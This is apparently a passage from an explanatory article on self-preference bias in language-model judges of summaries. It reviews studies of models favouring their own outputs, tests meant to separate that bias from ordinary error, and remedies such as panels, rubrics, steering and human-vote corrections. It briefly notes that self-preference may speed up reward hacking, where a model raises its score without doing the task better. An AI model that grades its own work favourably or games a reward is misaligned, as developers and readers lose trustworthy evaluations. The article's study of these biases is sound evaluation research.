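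GPT-4's original scores suggest that GPT-5.2 did judge its summaries more kindly than people had. GPT-4 picked its own CNN/DailyMail summaries with an average probability of 0.912. Suppose that it still judges that way, that the 59 cases are typical of its losses, and that it picks its own summary every time it hasn't lost. If the share of losses is $L$, then

$$1 - L \times (1 - 0.492) \geq 0.912, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L \leq 0.17$$

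GPT-5.2 therefore decided against GPT-4's summary in at most about 17 percent of those pairs, while people preferred the other model's summary in 40 percent of comparisons. Favouritism is only one possible reason for the gap. The 17 percent includes comparisons with human-written references, which GPT-4 may win more easily, and the 40 percent covers both datasets. People's mistakes also move their figure closer to 50 percent.

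The paper gives little information about how well GPT-5.2's verdicts match people's. The researchers say they tuned its prompt with "small-scale human validation" before using it on a larger set, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. (A table in the appendix instead describes the ground truth as coming from human-written summaries, which doesn't fit the main text.) The appendix does report agreement, but only among three other judge models and only on general instructions, translation and factual questions. The kappas were 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers warn that model-generated labels aren't a gold standard and recommend human ones for future work.

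Even with perfect labels, two summaries that lose to the same opponent need not be equally bad. One may miss a detail while the other gets the death toll wrong. When a stronger model's summary loses, it will tend to lose by less. The models that supplied GPT-4's comparison summaries appeared more than a year after GPT-4, so their losing summaries may well have been better than GPT-4's. If a fair judge would favour those summaries by 25 points, a judge with a real self-preference of 5 points would still get a measured score of −20.

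The researchers reply that stronger models lose less often and therefore contribute fewer comparison texts. Across all their tasks, judges' win rates correlated at 0.85 with those of the models they were matched to. But that shows only that the two groups win about equally often, not how badly they lose. The researchers also tried stricter matching, for instance by accepting only comparison answers with the same wrong result as the judge's. The overall pattern held, but they ran that check on maths, code and multiple-choice questions, where it is clear what counts as the same wrong result.

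The existing human votes would allow a small version of the control without GPT-5.2. People compared all three pairings of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the same 100 articles. A researcher could find the articles on which people preferred Llama 2's summary to both GPT models', or GPT-3.5's to both of the others, and check whether GPT-4 chose its own losing summary over the winner more often than it chose the other losing summary over the winner. Going by the overall win rates, there might be about 40 such cases. The sample would be small and people's votes on single pairs are noisy, but all the summaries would come from one experiment with matched formats.

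### What the 90 percent refers to

The summary experiments are a small part of the study, which covers 37,448 pairs of answers, 16 models and nine datasets. In its best-known result, the control removes 89.6 percent of measured self-preference on average. About half of the original findings remain statistically significant, and the researchers write that they don't dispute that self-preference exists.

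On several other tasks, the control left a clear remainder for some judges and none for others:

| Task | Judge | Cases | Picked its own losing answer | Left after the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | Qwen2.5 72B | 20 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Maths (MATH500) | Llama 3.2 3B | 144 | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Llama 3.2 3B | 210 | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
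| Factual questions | Gemma 2 9B | 283 | 28.9% | 12.3 points |
| Translation | Llama 3.1 8B | 690 | 42.4% | 3.1 points |

Averages hide this variation. On MATH500 the reported percentage reductions for 11 judges average 98.76 percent, which the researchers call "a near-total collapse". Seven of the judges ended below zero, which counts as a reduction of more than 100 percent, and they offset judges such as Qwen2.5 72B, which kept more than a third of its original rate.

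The lay summary on the conference's page for the paper says that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6 percent of reported instances. This is a different claim from a reduction of 89.6 percent in size. If every judge's rate fell from 50 points to 5, the reduction would be 90 percent, but every judge would still favour itself.

The researchers' measure of self-preference starts from the rate at which a judge picks its own losing text. A judge that chooses at random scores 50 percent on this measure, and the control correctly removes all of it. But if the summaries are equally good, the same judge has no excess preference, so the 90 percent can't simply be subtracted from an excess preference. Chae and colleagues cite the figure as a sign that most reported self-preference may come from measurement problems, but that reading is fair only for studies that count mistakes in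 the judge's favour.

Random error is a poor explanation for GPT-4's excess preference for its own summaries. Guessing pulls a self-preference score towards 0.5, so an unbiased GPT-4 that often guessed would have scored below the human figure of 0.60 against the other models. GPT-4 probably scored well above 0.60.

A more serious alternative is that GPT-4 consistently favours the style it writes in. The matched-error control can detect this if the other models' summaries share that style. To that extent, the negative results still count against a special preference for GPT-4's own text, even if "uncertainty" is a poor description of them.

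The researchers offer one more piece of evidence for uncertainty. They measured how undecided each judge was on losing texts with Shannon entropy, which for a two-way choice is 0 when the judge is certain and 1 when it gives each text a probability of one half:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Judges that were undecided about their own losing texts were about as undecided about those of other models (a correlation of 0.85). But similar entropy doesn't rule out a large self-preference, because entropy measures how undecided a judge is and ignores which summary it prefers. For example, a judge that gives its own summary a probability of 0.7 and another model's 0.3 strongly favours itself, yet the entropy is 0.88 in both cases.

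### When a model has good reason to prefer its own answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues measured how often a judge's preference for its own answer was justified. They used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs, where answers can be checked without a third-party judge. They tested 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and each judge compared its answers with those of the same seven opponents.

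Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. They also picked their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer in maths pairs with exactly one correct answer, it was right 96.57 percent of the time.

When its own maths answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, the same model still picked its own 86 percent of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose there are 100 pairs where only one answer is correct, and the model has the correct answer in 96 of them and always picks it. In the other four, it picks its own wrong answer 86 percent of the time, or in about 3.4 pairs. It then picks its own answer in about 99.4 pairs and is right in 96 of those, or 96.5 percent.

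A developer who sees only the first figure would trust this judge, while one who sees only the second would not. The matched-error control helps to interpret the second. In the repeat of the maths experiment, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 54.1 percent, and by subtraction it gave other models' wrong answers 34.1 percent. So a good part of its reluctance was ordinary error, but not all of it. (The repeat averaged probabilities instead of counting verdicts, which is probably why its starting figure is lower than 86 percent.)

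Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used a related control with newer judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their judges checked texts or programs against single requirements, such as "no commas", and a computer program determined whether each requirement was met. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

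On instruction-following, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On programming the ratios were often larger, and GPT-5's was about 20. However, GPT-5 judged 97 percent of the tests correctly, so it wrongly passed few of other models' failures. Even a modest rate of wrongly passing its own failures would therefore give a high ratio. Those failures also come from the problems it finds hardest, the situation Roytburg and colleagues warn about. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, so difficulty doesn't explain all of it.

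Guessing can't easily explain what Ansari and colleagues found on medical answers. Each of their eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Random errors move an answer towards the middle of a ranking, so a strong model that often guessed should rank its own answers lower than the other judges do. Terra, a GPT model whose answers came second overall, instead had one of the two largest preferences for its own answers. It could still be consistently favouring features that its own answers happen to have.

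By contrast, Guey and Bougault (2026) reported weak or no self-preference in four models that revised text to meet checkable instructions (*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*).

It is unclear how far any of this applies to summaries, because there is no answer key for which of two accurate summaries is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect similar patterns on subjective tasks, because the same training shapes a model's judgment there and because many such tasks contain facts that a judge can check, such as the death toll in a summary.

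### Pairs of equal quality

The matched-error control requires a losing summary, so it doesn't directly apply to pairs that people find equally good. Chen, Wei and colleagues also excluded such pairs because they studied only cases where exactly one answer was correct. The strongest evidence about judging error therefore comes from pairs that the usual definition of self-preference doesn't cover.

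When two summaries are equally good, a judge that guesses picks its own half the time, so guessing can't explain a score that is consistently above 0.5. A taste for certain kinds of summary still can. To test for such a taste, a researcher could use the same subtraction with tied summaries instead of losing ones. If a judge picks its own summary over an opponent's equally good one with a probability of 0.70, and another model's equally good summary over the same opponent's with a probability of 0.65, then 0.15 of the 0.20 above chance comes from a taste it also applies to other models' summaries. Only 0.05 depends on its own authorship or on features peculiar to its own text.

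The baseline that Yang and colleagues subtracted on general tasks is similar, but it uses different pairs rather than the same opponent's answer to the same question, so it controls less well for taste. To screen out judges that merely guess, they also had each model first compare 100 pairs of answers whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart on the 10-point scale, and kept only the models that picked the better answer at least 80 percent of the time.

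A matched test on summaries would need three summaries of the same article that people find equally good: one by the judge, one by another model and one by the opponent. People would have to compare each of the first two with the opponent's. Establishing that the summaries are equal on average, to within the 5-point margin used earlier, would take about 860 independent judgments per comparison, or about 1,700 in all.

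## When can a model's grading of summaries be trusted?

Few developers will collect 1,700 human judgments before comparing two summarisers. Whether a model can replace human judges depends on how the developer uses its grades. Self-preference does little harm when every summary comes from the same system. It does more harm when the model grades its own summaries against those from other developers' models, and its effects are hardest to predict when a developer uses the grades to train a summariser.

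### Comparing versions of one system

Suppose a developer changes a summariser's prompt and asks a judge built on the same model whether the summaries have improved. Let $q$ be the quality of a summary and $b$ the bonus that the judge gives to text by its own model. Both versions get the bonus, so it drops out:

$$(q_{\text{new}} + b) - (q_{\text{old}} + b) = q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}}$$

The developer may instead measure how often each version beats a fixed rival. The bonus then doesn't cancel exactly, but the versions still rank in the right order. In the choice model from earlier, a judge picks a text with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$. If the old version is as good as the rival and the new one is better by 0.4, the win rate rises from 50 to 60 percent with a fair judge and from 73 to 80 percent with a judge that has a bonus of 1. The developer learns correctly that the new prompt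 is better, but overestimates how well the system does against the rival.

This only works if the change doesn't affect the bonus. A judge that favours predictable wording may give a higher bonus to a version with plainer sentences, even if readers like both equally. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect. In the study by Liu, Moosavi and Lin, likelihood-based scorers most favoured summarisers that had the same fine-tuning as the scorer.

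Panickssery and colleagues compared summaries by original and fine-tuned models in this way, but they report no human ratings of the new summaries.

### Ranking systems from different developers

When systems from several developers compete, only some of them get the self-preference bonus. Pombal and colleagues measured this effect on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. Twelve models both answered and judged. The researchers compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five large models, and subtracted the judge's average leniency.

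On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. GPT-5's bonus didn't change its rank, because the majority vote already put it first by 8 points. If the models' scores were closer, a bonus of that size could change their order.

The majority vote gave GPT-5 a score of 71.2 and Gemma 47.7, but when the small Gemma model was the judge, the gap was only about 0.1 points. Relative to its average leniency, Gemma marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points and itself up by about 11. Random mistakes seem unlikely to explain this. They would also pull scores together, but they should have raised the weakest models most, and Gemma raised the two Llama models, which scored lowest, by only 0.5 and 1.6 points.

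GPT-4's grades of summaries put GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in the same order as people did, so any bias changed the gaps between them but not their order. In the 2026 study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, GPT-5.4 ranked above the human writers on coherence only when the models' grades for their own summaries were included. Crowd workers had also ranked it above them, so including those grades happened to bring the ranking into line with human judgement, but a developer would have needed the crowd workers' ratings to know that.

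### Training on a judge's verdicts

A developer can also train a summariser by sampling two summaries of an article and training on the one the judge prefers. Both summaries come from the same model, so a bonus for authorship alone wouldn't affect the choice. A preference for a certain style still could, and repeated training can amplify it.

Suppose that a summariser writes in two styles that readers like equally, and uses each half the time. When the two candidates differ in style, the judge picks the first style 62 percent of the time. If $p$ is the share of summaries in the first style, its share among the summaries that the developer keeps is

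$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p) \times 0.62$$

If the trained model reproduces that share, the first style rises from 50 percent to 56 percent after one round, 78 percent after five and 93 percent after ten. Readers would see no improvement, but the judge would pick the final model's summaries over the original's in 55 percent of pairs. A developer who tracked progress with the same judge would count that as a gain.

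If the candidates come from several models, a judge's bias towards its own summaries also matters, because the summariser then learns to imitate the judge. Pombal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which judges favoured models trained on text the judges had generated. A small summariser trained on a large model's summaries could therefore get an unearned advantage when the large model judges it.

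There is little direct evidence of harm. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better, but they leave testing this to future work. Yang and colleagues recommend checking a judge for bias before using its verdicts as training data. Neither group trained a summariser on a judge's verdicts to see whether readers found its summaries better.

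### Why more pairs don't help

An invented ranking shows why a large test can't make up for a biased judge. Readers split 50 to 50 between systems A and B. A judge built on A's model compares 5,000 pairs of their summaries and prefers A's in 62 percent. The standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{5000}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 60.7 to 63.3 percent. With 50,000 pairs it would run from 61.6 to 62.4 percent. The interval covers only the error from having sampled some articles and not others. The 12 points of bias are the same in every sample, so collecting more pairs only makes the wrong answer look firmer.

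### Correcting the judge with human votes

The developer can measure the bias on a small sample and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how the predictions were made. For an average, it takes the following form, which *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision policies, also uses:

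$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the judge picks A's summary and 0 if it picks B's, and $Y$ codes a human reader's choice the same way. The first term is the average of $f$ over $N$ pairs. The second is the mean difference between $Y$ and $f$ on the $n$ pairs that the reader and the judge have both compared.

In the example, readers judge 200 further pairs, one reader to each. They pick A's summary in 100 of them and the judge picks it in 124. The mean difference is −0.12, so the corrected win rate is 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.50. The correction requires a random sample of the pairs. If the developer gave readers only short articles, for instance, the correction would remove the judge's bias on short articles and might be wrong for the rest.

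The corrected figure is right on average, but it may not be precise. If $d$ is the share of pairs on which judge and reader disagree, and $g$ is the mean difference between them, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{N} + \frac{d - g^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the judge and the reader disagree on 37 percent of the 200 pairs, with the judge picking A and the reader B in 49 pairs, and the reverse in 25. The standard error is then about 4.3 points. The 200 human votes alone would give 3.5 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. If they disagree on 15 percent, with 27 pairs one way and 3 the other, the standard error falls to 2.7 points and the judge is useful. The bias is 12 points in both cases, but the judge agrees with readers on more pairs in the second.

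*PPI++* (2023) deals with the case in which the predictions make matters worse. It multiplies the judge's verdicts in both terms by a weight $\lambda$, which it chooses from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. These are the standard errors for the example, in percentage points, with the best weight in the last column:

| Judge and reader disagree on | Human votes alone | Original correction | Weighted correction |
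|---|---|---|---|
| 37% of pairs | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 15% of pairs | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

With these numbers, the original correction beats human votes alone only if the judge and the reader disagree on fewer than about 25 percent of pairs. Some judges meet that limit. When Barzdukas and colleagues had people check 283 majority verdicts by three judge models on XSUM summaries, people agreed with 80.2 percent of them. But the researchers had dropped pairs where the order of the summaries changed the verdict, and those pairs are often the closest in quality.

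Close pairs are a problem for any correction because readers disagree about them. The six readers who compared freelance writers' summaries with a model's had an agreement (alpha) of 0.07. If their choices had been split evenly between the two, with no ties, two readers would have disagreed on nearly half the pairs. At that rate, even a second human reader would fail the 25 percent test as the judge. So the correction saves least when people see no difference between two systems, which is when self-preference matters most.

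The original correction can still save some human judging if the model is a good judge. A 5-point equivalence test needs 860 human judgments without the correction. With 5,000 pairs judged by the model, the correction would reduce that to about 550 if the model disagreed with people on 15 percent of pairs, but raise it to about 1,450 if they disagreed on 37 percent.

An older kind of correction works backwards from the judge's error rates. Let $\hat{p}$ be the judge's raw share for A, $s_1$ the share of pairs won by A among readers that the judge also gives to A, and $s_0$ the same for B. Then

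$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + s_0 - 1}{s_1 + s_0 - 1}$$

In the case with 37 percent disagreement, $s_1$ is 0.75 and $s_0$ is 0.51, which gives 0.13 / 0.26 = 0.50. But the small denominator magnifies errors. If the sample estimate of $s_0$ had been 0.56, the result would have been 0.58. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches and derives conditions under which the prediction-powered approach is more precise in large samples.

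Most tests of these corrections use material other than summaries. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to judge six models' answers from Chatbot Arena, which already has human votes. The uncorrected verdicts could rank the models in the wrong order. A correction based on human votes for 10 percent of the data reduced the error in the win rate for all six models. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people label individual documents but each score covers a whole query. The arithmetic is the same for summaries, but how much labour it saves depends on how closely the judge agrees with readers, which a developer has to measure for each kind of summary.

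### Choosing a different judge

A judge that wrote none of the summaries can't favour its own text, but it can still share tastes with the models that wrote them. When people and models chose between scientific abstracts, three judges from other developers picked GPT-4's abstracts slightly more often than GPT-4 itself did. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, studied 12 models that write and rate image captions. They found that some pairs of models from different developers, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, strongly favoured each other's captions, but couldn't tell whether shared training data was the reason.

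In the 2026 study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, outside judges at least got the large differences between summaries right, but that doesn't show how such judges behave when readers are evenly split.

A developer who must use a model to judge summaries from its own model family can test the judge first, as Yang and colleagues did with general tasks. They looked for judges that picked the better answer in at least 80 percent of clear-cut pairs and had a self-preference of at most 8 points in either direction. Only three of the 20 models passed: an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi Linear.

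A judge needs to pass both parts of the test. Llama 3.2 3B had a self-preference of almost exactly zero, but it picked the better answer in only 51 percent of clear-cut pairs. Six other models judged well and still favoured their own answers by 9 points or more. The researchers also advise repeating the test, since a new version of a judge may behave differently.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges reduces the effect of one member's bias, by an amount that depends on how the panel combines its verdicts. Suppose two systems are equally good, one of five judges picks system A 62 percent of the time, and the other four choose evenly and independently. If the verdicts are averaged, A gets 52.4 percent of the votes. If the majority decides, A wins 54.5 percent of the time, because the biased judge decides every case in which the others split two to two.

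A panel of model judges reduces bias only to the extent that its members lean in different directions. Suppose five judges each pick model A's summary 62 percent of the time when people see no difference in quality. Averaging their picks leaves the figure at 62 percent, and a majority vote raises it to about 72 percent if their errors are independent.

Pombal and colleagues took majority votes from a panel made up of the largest judge in each of five model families. They used the ratio described earlier, in which 1 means no self-preference. On programming tasks, the ratio for GPT-5 fell from 20.2 when it judged alone to 4.2 when the panel judged its programs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On instruction-following tasks, the panel did not clearly change the ratio for any of the five models.

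Part of the remaining bias comes from shared errors. When every model's output had failed a requirement, the five judges agreed more than chance predicts on which failures to wrongly mark as passes (alpha of 0.31 on instruction-following and 0.15 on programming).

The paper's regression doesn't show its claim that the benefit comes mainly from including accurate judges. The regression predicts the average self-preference of the individual members, not of the panel, and more accurate members had higher self-preference ratios.

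Koyama and colleagues tested a panel of models against human ratings of image captions. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images and rated all the captions. After putting the ratings on a common scale, the researchers measured how many standard deviations each model's rating of its own captions was above the average from all 12 judges. InternVL2.5 had the highest score, 3.03. With 12 judges this score can't go much higher, so InternVL2.5 was nearly alone in rating its captions so highly. The score doesn't show how large the gap was in points, though, because even a small gap produces a high score if the other judges' ratings are close together.

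The panel combined five models, with weights fitted to human ratings. It gave InternVL's captions a score of 0.34 and GPT-4o's captions 0.23, whereas GPT-4o gave its own captions 1.08. The panel's agreement with people (Kendall's tau, times 100) was 56.4 on one set of human ratings and 59.0 on another, compared with 56.1 and 61.5 for GPT-4o alone. The panel therefore removed most of the self-preference with little loss of accuracy. However, it underrated the captions of one of its own members by 0.90, so a panel can create a new bias while removing an old one.

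### Asking narrower questions

A *rubric* replaces one overall verdict with a list of yes-or-no questions. For the beach accident, the questions might be whether the summary reports two deaths and mentions the emergency landing. On instruction-following tasks, Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with rubrics than when judges compared two outputs directly. Rubrics did about as well as asking for a single score, so the main gain may come from not showing the judge its own text beside another model's.

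On the medical conversations, judges favoured themselves more on questions about communication than on questions about accuracy, and more on questions that describe a fault than on questions that describe a merit. If the same holds for summaries, "Does it say that a child died?" would be a safer question than "Does it read badly?". People also answer factual questions like the first far more consistently, as the RoSE ratings showed, so a developer would need fewer readers to check the judge. But factual questions don't cover qualities such as coherence, on which GPT-5.4 seemed to favour itself most.

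Yang and colleagues narrowed the question in a different way. Their judge compares two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the answer that wins on most of the five wins overall. This lowered the bias by an average of 31.5 percent in four models with strong self-preference. Much of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9 percent. That leaves an average fall of roughly 10 to 19 percent for the other three, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average.

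More reasoning doesn't seem to help. In the same experiment, asking judges to explain their choice first sometimes raised self-preference slightly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found little evidence that it reduces the bias once ordinary judging errors are taken into account. When Pombal and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicit settings for reasoning effort, its accuracy on instruction-following rose from 84 to 92 percent, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

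### Changing the judge itself

Barzdukas and colleagues tried steering (changing a model's internal activations), fine-tuning and a warning prompt on Llama 3.1 8B as a judge of XSUM summaries. They also tested a second version of steering, which reversed fewer of Llama's justified choices than the version described earlier. Without author labels, both versions reversed 97 percent of the choices that three outside judges had called unjustified, but the second still reversed 47 percent of Llama's justified choices of its own summary and 50 percent of its correct choices of GPT-3.5's.

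Whether this version of steering helps overall depends on how common each kind of case is. The paper doesn't give those shares, but its agreement figures limit them. People agreed with the outside judges on 84.7 percent of the justified choices, 90.5 percent of the correct choices of the rival's summary and 43.8 percent of the unjustified choices. Overall agreement was 80.2 percent, so the unjustified choices must make up between 11 and 22 percent of the cases that people checked. If those cases are typical, steering made Llama a worse judge by the outside judges' standard, because it corrected at most 21 percent of all verdicts and spoiled at least 38 percent.

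Fine-tuning Llama on the outside judges' verdicts was less drastic. It reversed 49 percent of the unjustified choices, 11 percent of the justified ones and 8 percent of the cases where Llama had correctly chosen the rival. By the same calculation, the net effect is between a loss of 4 points and a gain of 5. A prompt that warned Llama about self-preference reversed none of the unjustified choices.

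Rewording summaries to hide their author is another option, but the evidence for it comes from reading questions. The table sets out how well researchers have tested each remedy:

| Remedy | Measured effect | Tested on summaries? | Checked against people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out marks for the judge's own summaries (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues) | Moved the human–GPT-5.4 gap in coherence by 0.15 points out of 5 | Yes | Yes, crowd workers rated the same summaries |
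| Majority vote of five judges (Pombal and colleagues) | Large reduction for GPT-5 on programming, no clear change on instruction-following | No | No, computer programs checked the output |
| Weighted panel (Koyama and colleagues) | Removed most self-preference | No, image captions | Yes |
| Rubrics (Pombal and colleagues) | Less self-preference than direct comparison, about the same as single scores | No | No |
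| Choice on five criteria (Yang and colleagues) | 31.5% less on average in four models | No | Only whether the answers were equally good |
| Steering (Barzdukas and colleagues) | Reversed 97% of unjustified choices and about half or more of the justified ones | Yes, XSUM | Only the outside judges' verdicts |
| Correction with human votes (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*) | Smaller error in win rates for all six models | No, chatbot answers | Yes |

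For a ranking, the best-supported approach is to exclude each model's verdicts on its own summaries and check the remaining judges against a random sample of human votes. The other remedies may reduce the bias, but without that sample a developer can't tell by how much.

### What a report should disclose

A reader of a model-graded comparison can judge the risk of self-preference only if the report gives enough detail:

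- the exact version of each judge, and whether it or a related model wrote any of the summaries, supplied training data for a summariser or chose the summaries that a summariser learned from
- the full prompt, including whether it named the authors, and the average length of each system's summaries
- how often the verdict changed when the order of the summaries was swapped, and how the report counts those pairs
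- the results with and without each judge's verdicts on its own summaries
- how many human judgments the researchers collected, how they chose the pairs and readers, whether readers could declare a tie, and how often readers agreed with one another and with the judge
- the judge's raw win rate, the human win rate and the corrected estimate, with an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human sample
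- for any claim that two systems are equally good, the margin and the result of an equivalence test

For the invented ranking, the core of such a statement could be short:

Model A, which wrote system A's summaries, also judged all 5,000 pairs and preferred system A's summary in 62 percent of them. Readers judged 200 further pairs chosen at random, with one reader per pair. They preferred system A's summary in 50 percent and disagreed with model A on 37 percent. System A's corrected win rate is 50 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 43 to 57 percent. These data do not show that either system is better, or that the two are equal to within 5 points.
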